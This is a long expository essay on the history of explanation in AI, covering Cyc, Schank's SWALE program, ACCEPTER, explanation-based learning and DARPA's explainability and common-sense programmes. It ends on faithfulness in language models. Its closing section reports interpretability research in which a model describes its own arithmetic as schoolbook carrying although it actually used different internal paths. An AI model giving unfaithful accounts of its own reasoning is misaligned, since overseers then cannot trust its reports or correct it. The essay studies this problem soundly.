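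Long chains of reasoning are more useful when nobody knows the connection yet. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc received statistical links between mutations and diseases, many of them spurious, and looked for a causal path that could account for each. One path ran from a mutation through a nearby gene, a protein and about ten further steps to early osteoporosis. If the path was right, the patient would also have slightly raised levels of vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patient database. The path explains the patient's disease as well as recording Cyc's reasoning, and the vitamin D prediction lets people test the explanation without having to trust every step.

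### Cyc after Lenat

Cyc took longer and influenced other researchers less than Lenat had hoped, but its commercial side grew in the 2010s. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat argued that playing Go well is very different from holding a conversation that leads people to make decisions "involving human life". After Lenat's death, Wolfram agreed with him in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that a useful artificial intelligence needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world. Wolfram called storing that knowledge as logic "a very classic approach" that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised.

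Others have judged Cyc a failure. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes the writer Yuxi Liu, who estimated that its roughly 30 million assertions had taken about 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars, and concluded that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, and suggests that this may be because the system is closed. Cyc's main advantage is that people can inspect its reasons, but because it is closed, outsiders cannot easily check how well its explanations work.

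The project was still going in June 2025, according to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), which argues for building a new store of explicit knowledge. Commercial knowledge graphs, such as Google's, mostly record relationships among real people, places and things, and have avoided everyday common sense. The paper acknowledges that large language models do very well on tasks that require knowledge about the world.

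That success undermines one of Lenat's original reasons for entering everything by hand. Hardly anyone writes down that people stay dead once they have died, so he thought a program could not learn it from text. Language models have since acquired a great deal of such knowledge from text, and many of them would now pass McCarthy's test on the trip to the airport. But most of this knowledge is implicit, so users cannot look up which fact led to an answer, as users of Cyc can.

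## How did Schank's group build explanations from everyday experience?

McCarthy and Lenat expected programs to reason from general statements about the world. Roger Schank, at Yale University, thought people seldom reason that way. In his view, when something surprises people, they tend to remember an earlier surprise and try the same explanation again. In the 1980s his group built programs that did this to explain events in the news, not their own steps.

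### Scripts

The group's work on explanation grew out of programs for understanding stories. Stories leave much unsaid, and a program that drew every inference it could from each sentence soon had far too many. Schank and Abelson (1977), in *Scripts, plans, goals, and understanding*, offered a shortcut called a script, a stored outline of a familiar situation. In the restaurant script, a customer waits for a table, sits down, orders, eats and pays. A program can match a story to the script and fill in the missing events. It can also explain why a customer left a tip, but Leake and Owens (1986) observe in *Organizing Memory for Explanation* that its explanation is only that this is what typically happens in restaurants. Clancey's outline of how an infection develops worked in much the same way.

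Scripts were too separate from one another. *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer* (Schank and Leake, 1989) gives the example of a patient whose doctor refuses a credit card. The patient will expect the dentist to refuse it too, but a program with one script for doctors and another for dentists would learn nothing about dentists from this. In Schank's later theory, doctor and dentist visits could share a single scene for paying.

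Scripts also gave little help when events departed from the outline. A later Yale program, IPP, read newspaper stories about terrorism, including one about a gunman who took hostages at the Iraqi embassy in Paris. He surrendered to French police, and Iraqi officials then shot him. IPP could identify the shooting as unusual but could not explain it. The program learned by counting what stories had in common, and after reading about two bombings in India that each killed two people, it generalized that bombings in India always kill two people.

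### Explanation patterns

In his book *Explanation Patterns* (1986), Schank proposed that memory also holds explanations. An explanation pattern is an explanation stored with the reasoning behind it. In *Modifying Explanations to Understand Stories*, Kass says that a script outlines a whole restaurant meal, while a pattern might record why a waiter failed to bring the food.

Schank and Leake describe six parts of a pattern, using "killed for the insurance money" as their example:

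1. The surprising event it explains, here an untimely death.
2. Conditions under which it is probably right, such as heavy insurance and a suspicious beneficiary.
3. Conditions under which it is worth trying even if it doesn't fit yet, such as the dead person's wealth.
4. A chain of beliefs. The beneficiary dislikes the policyholder and wants money, inheriting would bring a lot of it, and inheriting requires the policyholder to die.
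5. A rule of thumb for planning, in this case that murder can bring wealth and remove an enemy at the same time.
6. Earlier cases, such as deaths in films and mafia killings.

A pattern can be adapted because its chain of beliefs shows which beliefs depend on which. If one belief is wrong for a new case, the program can look for a replacement that supports the same conclusion.

An explanation pattern only had to be something that people use, even if it was incorrect or irrational, so proverbs and old wives' tales counted. Schank recalls canvassing for an anti-war candidate and meeting a man who said that he had fought in the Second World War at Schank's age, and that it was now Schank's turn. Cyc's statements, by contrast, were supposed to be true at least by default.

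### The death of Swale

Schank's group named its program SWALE after the best three-year-old racehorse of 1984, who won the Belmont Stakes and died about a week later. The group's papers describe Swale dead in his stall, but Indiana University's *Creativity by Case-Based Reasoning (CBR)*, a later web page about the project, describes him collapsing outside his stable after a light gallop. People in racing had many theories, but nobody established the cause of death.

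SWALE received facts in a formal notation, not as newspaper text, and tried to fit each one into its memory. When it received the fact of the Belmont victory, it placed the horse in its outline of a racehorse's life: a few years of racing, a few years at a stud farm, and then death. Swale's death came far too early for this outline, so the program classified it as a premature event, one of 14 types of anomaly.

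The program then searched for patterns that explained premature deaths, beginning with racehorses and moving up to animals in general. It found that animals sometimes get run over, but people supervise racehorses too closely for that. Next it checked what was unusual about Swale, who was in much better physical condition than an ordinary racehorse. Under "death" and "good physical condition" it found Jim Fixx, a famous advocate of jogging who had died while running. In the Fixx pattern, jogging involves running, running is exertion, and exertion overtaxes a hereditary heart defect and causes a heart attack.

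SWALE rejected this at first, since joggers are human. But in the chain of beliefs, jogging mattered only because it made Fixx run. The program had information on two things that Swale did regularly, racing and eating oats. Racing also involves running, so the program replaced jogging with racing. The new explanation contradicted none of the program's beliefs, but there was no evidence that Swale had a heart defect, so the search continued.

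SWALE retrieved the old wives' tale that too much sex will kill you. Racehorses do not breed until they retire, so the program applied a repair rule that replaces a future event with thoughts about it. The rule makes more sense for share prices, which can rise before a company launches a product because investors anticipate the launch. SWALE then searched for a link between thinking about sex and dying, and found three. The table shows what happened to these and other ideas.

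| Explanation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle ran him over | Rejected | People supervise racehorses closely |
| He took an overdose of recreational drugs | Rejected | A horse cannot inject itself |
| He became depressed and killed himself | Rejected | The program assumed that animals cannot foresee the effects of dying |
| He was distracted and had an accident | Rejected | People supervise racehorses closely |
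| He became excited and had a heart attack | Possible | Nothing confirmed that he was excited |
| Racing strained a defective heart | Accepted | His racing confirmed that he ran, though nothing confirmed the defect |

The program's assumption about what animals can foresee ruled out suicide but, rather inconsistently, did not rule out an explanation in which the horse daydreamed about the stud farm. SWALE also adapted the overdose explanation to one in which a trainer accidentally gave Swale too much of a performance-enhancing drug.

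Before accepting an explanation, SWALE checked whether it was relevant, believable and detailed enough. A relevant explanation had to show why the program's expectation had failed, here by naming something that could kill a horse before old age. How much detail it needed depended on who was asking. A detective needed to know whether the death was natural, accidental or criminal, so a heart attack was specific enough.

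Finally, SWALE compared Swale with Fixx, generalised as little as it could, from jogging and racing to physical exertion, and stored the result. When it later processed the story of Last Chance Louie, a racehorse that died a few weeks after the Kentucky Derby, it retrieved the new pattern and accepted it unchanged.

### A good guess about a horse

MYCIN explained its reasoning to a physician, whereas SWALE built explanations for its own use. It accepted an explanation that agreed with what it already believed, much as people do when they decide whether an explanation makes sense to them. This test rejects many nonsensical explanations, but a false one can easily pass. Swale's heart defect remained a guess, but the program stored the explanation and reused it for Louie's death, again without evidence of a defect. Reusing the explanation made Louie's death quicker to explain, but it didn't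 make a heart attack a more likely cause.

Schank and Leake were interested in creativity, which they saw mainly as finding old knowledge and adapting it to a new use. Kass wrote that the group cared much more about developing interesting hypotheses than about avoiding bad ones. By that standard the program did well, since even its silly explanations came from steps that people could understand.

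The demonstration is more convincing about adapting explanations than about finding them. Leake and Owens had collected people's own theories about Swale's death, including one that he had died like Jim Fixx. The researchers then gave the program a Fixx pattern and filed it under good physical condition, where a search for Swale's unusual features would find it. SWALE could not yet file new patterns under the features that had made an event surprising, so it carried out a comparison that people had already made. This one example is little evidence that the program would find a useful reminder for an event its builders had not discussed.

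The group studied a wider range of surprises, using a list of more than 170 anomalies and explanations. In *Types of Explanations*, Kass and Leake (1987) thank members of Yale's artificial intelligence laboratory for contributing explanations they had come across. The lab was a convenient source, but its members' examples were hardly representative of what puzzles people in general.

### What the explanation is for

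A true explanation may be useless to the person who asked for it. In *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation*, Leake (1991) imagines a company whose managers promise not to lay anyone off but a week later reportedly plan to dismiss 20 percent of the staff. A worker who wants warning of future layoffs needs to know that the falling share price forced the decision, because share prices are easy to watch. A local politician needs a cause that the government can change, such as high taxes. Someone who still has a job may care most that the workers had no union. All of these explanations can be true, but none can include every cause, so Leake argues that the explainer's purpose must determine which causes matter.

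He listed nine such purposes and built ACCEPTER, which evaluated explanations for SWALE and also ran by itself. It judged causes by nine criteria:

| Criterion | Question about the cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | Does it come early enough to act on? | Flames burning through a rocket's seals come too late to stop the launch |
| Knowability | Can the explainer detect it? | An electrocardiogram can reveal a horse's heart defect |
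| Distinctiveness | Was it unusual? | The space shuttle Challenger's launch was routine, but the cold weather was not |
| Predictive power | Does it make the outcome likely? | Speeding can burst a tyre but usually doesn't |
| Causal force | Did it bring the outcome about? | "All New Haven restaurants are bad" predicts a bad meal without causing it |
| Independence | Will something else bring it back? | A faulty power supply will burn out a new fuse |
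| Repairability | Can the explainer fix it? | A driver can reattach a loose hose |
| Blockability | Can the explainer prevent it? | An astronaut can refuse to fly |
| Desirability | Was the act itself good or bad? | Drugging a racehorse is illegal |

An explanation must meet different requirements for different purposes. To predict an event, a person needs causes that are timely, knowable, distinctive and predictive. ACCEPTER found that the cold weather met all four requirements for Challenger, which exploded after cold made its booster seals brittle. An astronaut could use that explanation to refuse to fly on cold days. To assign blame for Swale's death, the program could accept the explanation about the trainer's drugs. It inferred that the trainer could not have expected a fatal overdose but had still chosen to do something illegal.

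Leake's view accounts for the migraine patients who wanted to know what might trigger a headache rather than how the disease worked. It also means that an explanation intended to deceive can count as good if it serves the explainer's purpose. Leake describes a film scene in which a used car stalls during a test drive. The salesman says he must have put expensive petrol in it by mistake, and that the car hates expensive petrol.

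ACCEPTER checked plausibility separately, but only against its stored beliefs. When a user proposed that Russia had sabotaged Challenger, the program returned the objection that Russia would not risk such a confrontation with the United States. When the user substituted Libya, it rated the explanation as more reasonable because its beliefs described Libya as more willing to take risks.

ACCEPTER handled about 20 simple stories and 30 explanations. A human user had to supply the purpose and, when the program ran by itself, choose the explanation to evaluate. It could therefore show that the criteria distinguish between explanations in these stories, but not that a program could work out what a person needed to know. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson later ran a user study of programs that explain their decisions by showing past cases. *Cases are King*, which reports the study, still found little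 research on what makes such explanations effective.

### Proving that something is a cup

Other researchers used "explanation" more strictly. In explanation-based learning, a program learns a general rule from one example by first proving that the example fits a concept. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) defines an explanation as "a proof that the example satisfies the concept definition."

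Their cup example, adapted from earlier work by Patrick Winston and colleagues, starts with a definition by function. A cup is anything liftable, stable and open at the top. The program also has rules that connect these functions with visible features:

light(x) ∧ has-handle(x) → liftable(x)

flat-bottomed(x) → stable(x)

has-upward-hollow(x) → open-vessel(x)

It then receives a description of one cup, which is light, has a handle, a flat bottom and a hollow facing upward, and belongs to Edgar. The rules prove that this object is a cup. The proof never uses the owner or the colour, so the program drops them. It replaces the particular object with a variable and obtains a rule for recognising cups by sight:

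light(x) ∧ has-handle(x) ∧ flat-bottomed(x) ∧ has-upward-hollow(x) → cup(x)

A program that only looked for common features would need many cups to discover that Edgar was irrelevant. The new rule doesn't cover every cup, since a paper cup has no handle. But anything it accepts is a cup if the original definition and rules are right.

DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, describe a cup with a suitcase handle over the top, like a small pail. It passes the program's proof that it is a cup, but nobody can easily hold it by the handle and drink from it. Adding "drinkable" to the definition does not solve the problem, because the handle that makes the object liftable also puts the hand in the way. DeJong and Mooney suggested letting the program fail with such a cup and then search its proof for the step that caused the failure.

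Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that for most real tasks nobody has rules complete enough for a proof. For example, nobody can use economics to prove that a share will double in price. Leake thought that people often manage without such rules. A driver who knows only that cold has something to do with why a car won't start can still put the car in the garage on cold nights.

### Three meanings of "explanation"

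Southwick distinguished two meanings of "explanation", an account of an event in the world and a report of how a program reached its answer. Proof was a third meaning. Swale's death shows how different the three are. That racing strained a defective heart is an account of the event. It could not have been proved, because no available facts established that the horse had the defect. A report of the program's run would describe how SWALE found the case of Jim Fixx stored under "good physical condition" and replaced jogging with racing.

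SWALE's account gave the chain of beliefs that the program had actually accepted. But anyone deciding how seriously to take it would also want to read the report, which shows that the program's only information about Swale's habits was that he raced and ate oats.

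## Did the demand for accuracy separate explanation research from commonsense research?

Schank's group gave its programs everyday knowledge so they could explain events, while most expert systems explained their advice using only their own specialised rules. Ontolog Forum criticises the second approach in a preliminary summary of the sessions on common sense at the 2019 Ontology Summit, a series of online meetings about explanation. It describes the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s as brittle and says their builders had a "technical but not commonsense" idea of an explanation facility. The facility printed the rules the program had applied, which the builders considered an explanation.

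The demand for accuracy may have kept explanation research and commonsense research apart. The summary does not claim this, but there is a reasonable case for it. A trace of a program's reasoning can be perfectly accurate however little the program knows. MYCIN's templates translated the alcoholism rule as readily as a rule about gram stains, and would have translated a nonsensical rule too. Builders who put accuracy first could therefore finish an explanation facility without giving the program any everyday knowledge, and a test of accuracy would never reveal the gap. McCarthy's definition of common sense, meanwhile, required a program only to reach obvious conclusions, not to explain them. If each group could succeed without the other's work, neither had much reason to read it. If builders had judged explanations by whether an outsider could follow them, they would soon have needed the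 knowledge that McCarthy was trying to formalise.

### Different users and different tests

The two groups worked for different people. Clancey (2019) recalls that expert-system projects of the 1970s treated explanation as an "obvious design requirement", and that the MYCIN team used its explanation system every day to refine its models of disease and diagnosis. Buchanan and Shortliffe remembered the project's early aims less clearly, but Clancey's account fits Davis's emphasis on debugging. His account implies that the most regular readers of MYCIN's explanations were its builders, who could supply the missing common sense themselves.

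Much early commonsense research had no users. The Advice Taker was a proposal, and Hayes deliberately put off writing programs. When Lenat's team did build a large system, they wanted it to work across many subjects, whereas a hospital or accounting firm wanted good advice on a single subject.

Where the papers were published gives the hypothesis less support. Ye and Johnson's experiments on auditors and Gregor and Benbasat's review appeared in *MIS Quarterly*, a journal about business information systems that few logicians would have had reason to read. But in the 1980s the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published both explanation research, including Clancey's article on MYCIN's rules and Swartout's on XPLAIN, and McCarthy's work on formalising commonsense knowledge. Hayes's manifesto appeared in a collection about expert systems. The groups also shared their basic methods. According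 to a history column in *Communications of the ACM*, the major textbooks of the period covered only symbolic approaches, which represent knowledge in explicit statements and rules.

Counting how often each literature cited the other would be a more direct test, but nobody seems to have published such a count. Without one, it is hard to say how separate the two groups were, let alone why.

### Why accuracy might have brought them together

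Commonsense research is also older than explanation research. McCarthy presented the Advice Taker in 1958, about 15 years before MYCIN printed its first rule in English, so explanation facilities can't have caused the original division. At most, they could have kept the two kinds of research apart after they had begun separately.

Researchers in the two areas also knew each other. Davis and Lenat published their doctoral research in one book in 1982, two years before Lenat started Cyc. Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), a transcript from a meeting of expert-systems pioneers, lists Lenat as a participant alongside founders of expert-system companies. In his foreword to the book on MYCIN, Newell wrote that the team "continually explored" the full range of ideas in artificial intelligence. McCarthy studied MYCIN closely enough to find out how it would handle a case of cholera.

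Some explanation researchers also dealt with everyday knowledge. Clancey found commonsense facts among MYCIN's rules, and Swartout built a common-sense principle about drug doses into XPLAIN. In the Ontology Summit's own history, Ontolog Forum connects the two subjects. It presents Clancey's findings as part of the reason for MYCIN's limited explanations, then describes Cyc as partly an attempt to avoid the same problems.

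The hypothesis itself also has a weakness, because a strict demand for accuracy increases the need for everyday knowledge if the builder also wants people to understand the explanation. A builder who is willing to print stored sentences can simply type in a familiar reason. But if the explanation has to report what the program used, the builder first has to give the program that reason to use.

Relaxing the demand for accuracy did not reliably bring programs closer to common sense. REX could depart from the expert system's steps, but Wick and Thompson gave it a textbook account of its subject. Cyc reports its reasoning in great detail, and much of that reasoning consists of things everyone knows. If accuracy had been the main obstacle, we would expect REX to use more common sense than Cyc. The demand for accuracy could have kept common sense out only where builders stopped once they had an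 accurate trace. Many did stop there, and we need to explain why.

### Cost, customers and decline

One reason is that common sense was extremely hard to put into a program. David Gunning, then a programme manager at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), reviewed six decades of attempts in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018). He called Cyc impressive but judged that it had not become a generally useful source of common sense. He mainly blamed its symbols, which either applied to a thing or did not, and never quite matched human concepts. Developers had to adapt Cyc's general categories to each application, and found the whole system hard to understand. Gunning had once been a vice president of Cycorp, the company that developed Cyc.

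John Sowa, a specialist in knowledge representation, made a similar complaint in a discussion recorded in Ontolog Forum's *Overview of Commonsense Knowledge and Explanation* (2018). After 34 years, he wrote, Cyc's developers still needed a new microtheory for every new application. MIT Technology Review's *The US military wants to teach AI some basic common sense* (2018) calls building commonsense databases by hand an "essentially never-ending task".

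Collecting the knowledge automatically didn't solve the problem. The program NELL had been reading the Web since January 2010 and had gathered 120 million beliefs, each with a level of confidence. Gunning thought its handling of meaning was too shallow for much beyond looking up answers. He suspected that people often rely instead on quick mental simulations based on what they have seen and done. Most people, when asked whether an elephant can fit through a doorway, picture the elephant and the door. In 1980, no available system could have given MYCIN this kind of reasoning.

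Customers had little reason to pay for programs with common sense, because a physician already has common sense but may not know the latest treatment for meningitis. Investors still had similar priorities in 2019, according to Ontolog Forum. They saw explanation as a costly add-on and undervalued commonsense reasoning even more because it looked simple. This is a general impression, not a survey, but it describes a plausible obstacle to both kinds of research. It would also help explain why companies bought narrow programs that could explain their rules and did not insist on more.

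The decline of expert systems then removed a setting in which explanation research and commonsense research might have been combined. A history column in Communications of the ACM says that interest in artificial intelligence reached its twentieth-century peak in the 1980s, and attributes the peak to enthusiasm for expert systems. Computer History Museum's *AAAI-17 Invited Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) history* dates the fascination with expert systems from about 1970 to 1993, after which the technology became part of ordinary software.

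Explanation research faded with expert systems, though historians disagree about when. Confalonieri and colleagues date the decline to after the mid-1980s, while *Asking Why in AI* describes a phase of interest that lasted until the early 1990s and left the problem partly unsolved. The later date fits better with Moore and Paris's 1991 requirements and Wick and Thompson's 1992 article. Either way, the decline can explain why nobody finished joining explanation and commonsense research, but not why the two were separate while expert systems were popular.

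The difficulty of common sense explains more of the separation than the demand for accuracy does, because every kind of builder faced it throughout the period. It also helps explain why Clancey concentrated on strategy. Accurate traces made common sense easier to postpone by giving builders something useful to offer in the meantime, but that is a much smaller role than the original hypothesis gives to accuracy.

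### Two programmes, one manager

In the 2010s DARPA funded explanation research and commonsense research through separate programmes, both of which Gunning managed at first. The agency did not judge explanations mainly by whether they matched a program's steps.

| | Explainable AI | Machine Common Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | May 2017 to 2021 | Planned to start in June 2019 and last 48 months |
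| Goal | Help users understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems | Give AI systems an infant's grasp of the world and an adult's general knowledge |
| Tests | Experiments with users | Tests adapted from infant research, and questions about everyday situations |
| Success | Users understand the system, perform better and know when to trust it | The system matches infants' abilities and answers the questions correctly |

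Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented the first programme, which included the psychology of explanation, to researchers on 11 August 2016. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, write that the early systems could report their inference steps but did not give users the understanding they needed. Newer machine-learning systems performed better, but people could not see how they worked. DARPA paid 11 teams to build systems that could explain themselves and a twelfth team to study explanation in people.

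The teams were to compare versions of a task in which the system explained every decision, gave partial explanations, or gave none, along with a version that used a standard system that couldn't explain anything. The experimenters measured how satisfied users were, how well they did the task, and whether they could predict what the system would do in a new situation. The prediction test measures fidelity indirectly, because a user who has read a persuasive but inaccurate explanation should predict badly.

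Matt Turek, whom DOT&E's *XAI* (2022) names as the project's lead, later summarised the user studies, which had 12,700 participants. His *Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved performance only on tasks difficult enough for people to need them. Explanations helped more when the system was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. They could also slow people down, because interpreting them takes effort.

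In one of these studies, radiologists looked at chest images along with examples chosen to show how a program recognised a collapsed lung. They predicted the program's answer better than they predicted whether the patient had the condition. They had apparently learned something accurate about the program from the examples. To judge the program's advice, a user would also need to know about the lung.

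Gunning's second programme was part of AI Next, a $2 billion DARPA campaign, according to DSIAC's *Can Common Sense Be Built into AI?* (2018). DARPA's call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), lists Gunning as the technical contact and sets out two approaches. Some teams would build programs that learned about objects, places and people's actions, as children do in their first 18 months. Others would build a store of general knowledge, mostly from the Web, that could answer questions.

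For the first approach, DARPA borrowed a method from psychologists, who study what babies expect by showing them something impossible. Babies expect an object to move along a continuous path, for instance, and are surprised if it seems to jump. A program would watch videos of such events and produce a measurable signal of surprise. DARPA wanted the programs to match infants on 30 percent of such milestones in the first year and 80 percent in the fourth. For the second approach, the target rose from answering 50 percent of questions correctly to 80 percent.

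One set of questions asked for the most likely hypothesis behind some observations, which is an explanation of an event in Southwick's sense. But none of the tests required a program to explain how it reached its answer.

DARPA (2022) reported that an algorithm trained only in simulation let a robot hand grasp more than 93 percent of unfamiliar objects, compared with 78 percent for existing methods. It also reported that a two-legged robot called Cassie learned to adjust its walk while carrying sloshing liquid. These skills are useful, but they are very different from explaining something to a physician. Howard Shrobe was managing the programme by then, and C4ISRNET's *DARPA adding common sense to battlefield robots* (2022) reported that the programme had about a year and a half left.

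The programmes did share some institutions and ideas. The University of California, Berkeley and Oregon State University had teams in both. Alan Fern, who led Oregon State's work on explanation, is also listed as a contributor to *The Origins of Common Sense in Humans and Machines*, by Smith, Kosoy and colleagues. Song-Chun Zhu led a team at the University of California, Los Angeles that built explainable systems with and-or graphs, which break a scene or task into parts and alternatives. In his concept paper, Gunning named Zhu's work with these graphs as a promising basis for common sense.

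Berkeley researchers working on self-driving cars let users give a car advice in words, which could add knowledge of the world that it had missed in training. Turek reports that this made the cars safer and increased users' trust more than explanations alone did. McCarthy had wanted people to improve the Advice Taker in much the same way, by telling it things.

DARPA ran separate programmes for explanation and commonsense research, with different tests, even though the same person, who had worked on Cyc, had started both. Accuracy about a computer program's steps was not the overriding test in either. This suggests the subjects can remain separate without a demand for accuracy, perhaps because each is hard enough to fill its own programme. But an agency may divide its research for administrative reasons, and one agency's choices don't represent a whole field.

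### What people expect from an explanation

While DARPA's first programme was getting under way, Tim Miller argued that researchers on explainable AI had paid too little attention to how people explain things to each other. He surveyed work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and Confalonieri and colleagues draw three main findings from his survey. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They select only one or two causes. And they explain in conversation, taking account of what the other person knows. Confalonieri and colleagues agree that researchers had only recently begun to use these findings, and add that computer scientists had mostly studied how to generate explanations.

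This criticism fits machine learning better than earlier work on expert systems. MYCIN could explain why it had ruled out streptococcus, Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype selected which causes to mention, and Paris's program tried a new approach when a user typed "Huh?". Researchers had built all of this by about 1990, though usually in small prototypes. The historical essay *Learning from Artificial Intelligence's Previous Awakenings* (2018) argues that today's researchers could learn from how the expert-systems community dealt with intelligibility.

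DARPA's programme partly answers Miller. Its psychology team reviewed much the same kinds of research as he did and developed standards for judging explanations. Miller and Clancey were both co-authors of an essay in the team's series on the subject. But Clancey thought the first phase of the programme still ignored what users were doing when they needed an explanation. Someone with a few seconds to make a decision needs something quite different from someone with a week to plan. He also warned against treating explanation as a separate part to add at the end, and said that an explanation module would not have prevented the Boeing 737 Max 8 crashes. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, by one of the programme's teams, similarly reports that explanations had to be highly tailored to their setting and that rich causal explanations were not always easy to present.

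Miller's point about selecting causes also has limits. Confalonieri and colleagues cite an experiment by Kulesza and others in which oversimplified explanations reduced users' trust, and completeness seemed to help users understand a system more than soundness did. A short explanation may be natural in conversation but leave out what a user needs to predict the program's next decision.

A program can apply any of the three findings without giving up accuracy. It can select one cause from those it used, as Paris's program selected maintainability. But people sometimes misreport their own reasons, so a program that copied human explanations too closely could mislead its users in the same way.

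Miller's first finding shows why explanation needs common sense. In an example from Ontolog Forum, someone asks why a treatment caused swelling in the pancreas. They may want to know why it affected the pancreas instead of the liver, or they may be surprised that there was any swelling. The wording is the same either way, so to choose the right answer, a program has to work out what the person expected, which depends partly on what people generally know.

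### Trying to join the two

Gary Berg-Cross and Torsten Hahmann, who organised the Ontology Summit's commonsense sessions, started from the argument that common sense would have to make up a significant part of any computer-generated explanation, because explanations appeal to people's understanding of the world. In the summit's final statement, Baclawski, Bennett and colleagues (2020) wrote that developers still handled explanation unsystematically, if at all, and called on them to build it into how they design and maintain a system's knowledge.

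One speaker, Niket Tandon, described using a few general rules from everyday knowledge to stop a neural network from making absurd inferences. For example, a thing must exist before anyone can move or destroy it. According to Ontolog Forum, such rules improved precision by nearly 30 percent over other leading methods for tracking what happens to things in a described process. Tandon hoped they would also make the network's answers easier to explain, because the rules require the program to keep track of intermediate steps that a person can recognise.

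Tandon also compared two explanations of driving. A vehicle's control system reports that it is moving forward because there are no other cars in its lane. A person would say they are driving down the street because the lane is clear. "Clear" is the more natural word, but it also means there are no roadworks or fallen trees. If the system has checked only for cars, calling the lane clear would be an overstatement. To give the person's explanation accurately, it would have to check for those other obstacles too.

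## How do the two standards apply to language models?

MYCIN could report its steps accurately because it had stored them, but its reports often made little sense to students. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have the opposite problem. They learn from large amounts of human writing, including many explanations, so they can easily write one that suits a beginner and mentions a familiar cause. It is much harder to find out whether the explanation describes the calculation that produced the answer.

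If you ask a current language model why physicians avoid giving tetracycline to young children, it will probably mention the drug's effect on their teeth. MYCIN didn't contain that explanation, so Clancey had to look elsewhere for it in 1975. The explanation justifies advice against the drug, but it doesn't show how the model reached that advice. The model may have used the effect on teeth, or it may only have connected the drug's name with the child's age, as MYCIN did.

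### Written reasoning is not a trace

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes each token from all the text so far, including what it has just written. When multiplying 17 by 24, for example, a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. A chain of thought can therefore be part of how the model reaches its answer, unlike REX's explanations, which were produced after the expert system had finished.

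A language model's written reasoning isn't a trace like MYCIN's, which directly recorded the rules the program applied. The model generates this text the same way it generates a poem or a letter, so it may write "I multiplied" without having multiplied anything. The text also leaves out the calculation that produces each token, including any numbers in the answer.

Engineers could save all the numbers in those calculations. That would be a completely accurate trace, but nobody could read it as an account of multiplication. Davis had rejected a description of a chess program's registers for the same reason. People wrote MYCIN's rules, but nobody wrote the steps a language model uses, so researchers first have to discover them.

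### Faithfulness and plausibility

Machine-learning researchers have their own names for the two standards. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process) from its plausibility (how convincing it is to people). They traced the phrase "faithful interpretability" back to 1985, when expert systems were popular. Plausibility differs slightly from intelligibility, since an explanation can convince people who haven't understood it. Some machine-learning researchers use "fidelity" in a narrower sense, for how often a simplified model makes the same decisions as the original. A simplified model could score perfectly on that measure while reaching its decisions by different steps.

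At the time, some explanations came from a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. This training favoured text that sounded like a human explanation, whether or not it matched the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg gave the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation. They thought the worst case might be the judge mistaking that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

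They also argued that people should not judge faithfulness by reading explanations. Anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. In their made-up example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, even though the highlighting doesn't show how the model reached its answers.

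### How a model added 36 and 59

To check a model's account of itself, researchers need independent evidence about its calculation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", parts that often become active for something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. They traced which features influenced one another on a given question. Because the copy was imperfect, they also suppressed or replaced features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as they expected.

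In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. If the model had explained that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, it would have described part of its calculation correctly but left out the direct connection.

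For 36 + 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other worked out its last digit:

about 36 + about 60 → about 92

a number ending in 6 + a number ending in 9 → a number ending in 5

The first line doesn't add up exactly because the researchers' labels for the features are rough. Together the two results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When a user asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the 95 in this conversation too and found the same two paths.

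The schoolbook account is easy to follow and proves that 95 is correct, but it does not describe what the researchers found. If the model had answered 85, an engineer who believed the account and tried to correct the model would look for a forgotten carry, but the fault would more likely be in the estimate of the answer's size. Gorry had asked for accurate steps to prevent this kind of wasted effort.

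Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people usually describe carrying the 1. Its ability to add came from gradual adjustments to its internal numbers that improved its answers, and neither process required the explanation to match the method.

Some models other than Claude also use unfamiliar methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represented numbers along a kind of spiral. They proposed that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which works somewhat like moving a clock hand forward from one number by the amount of the other.

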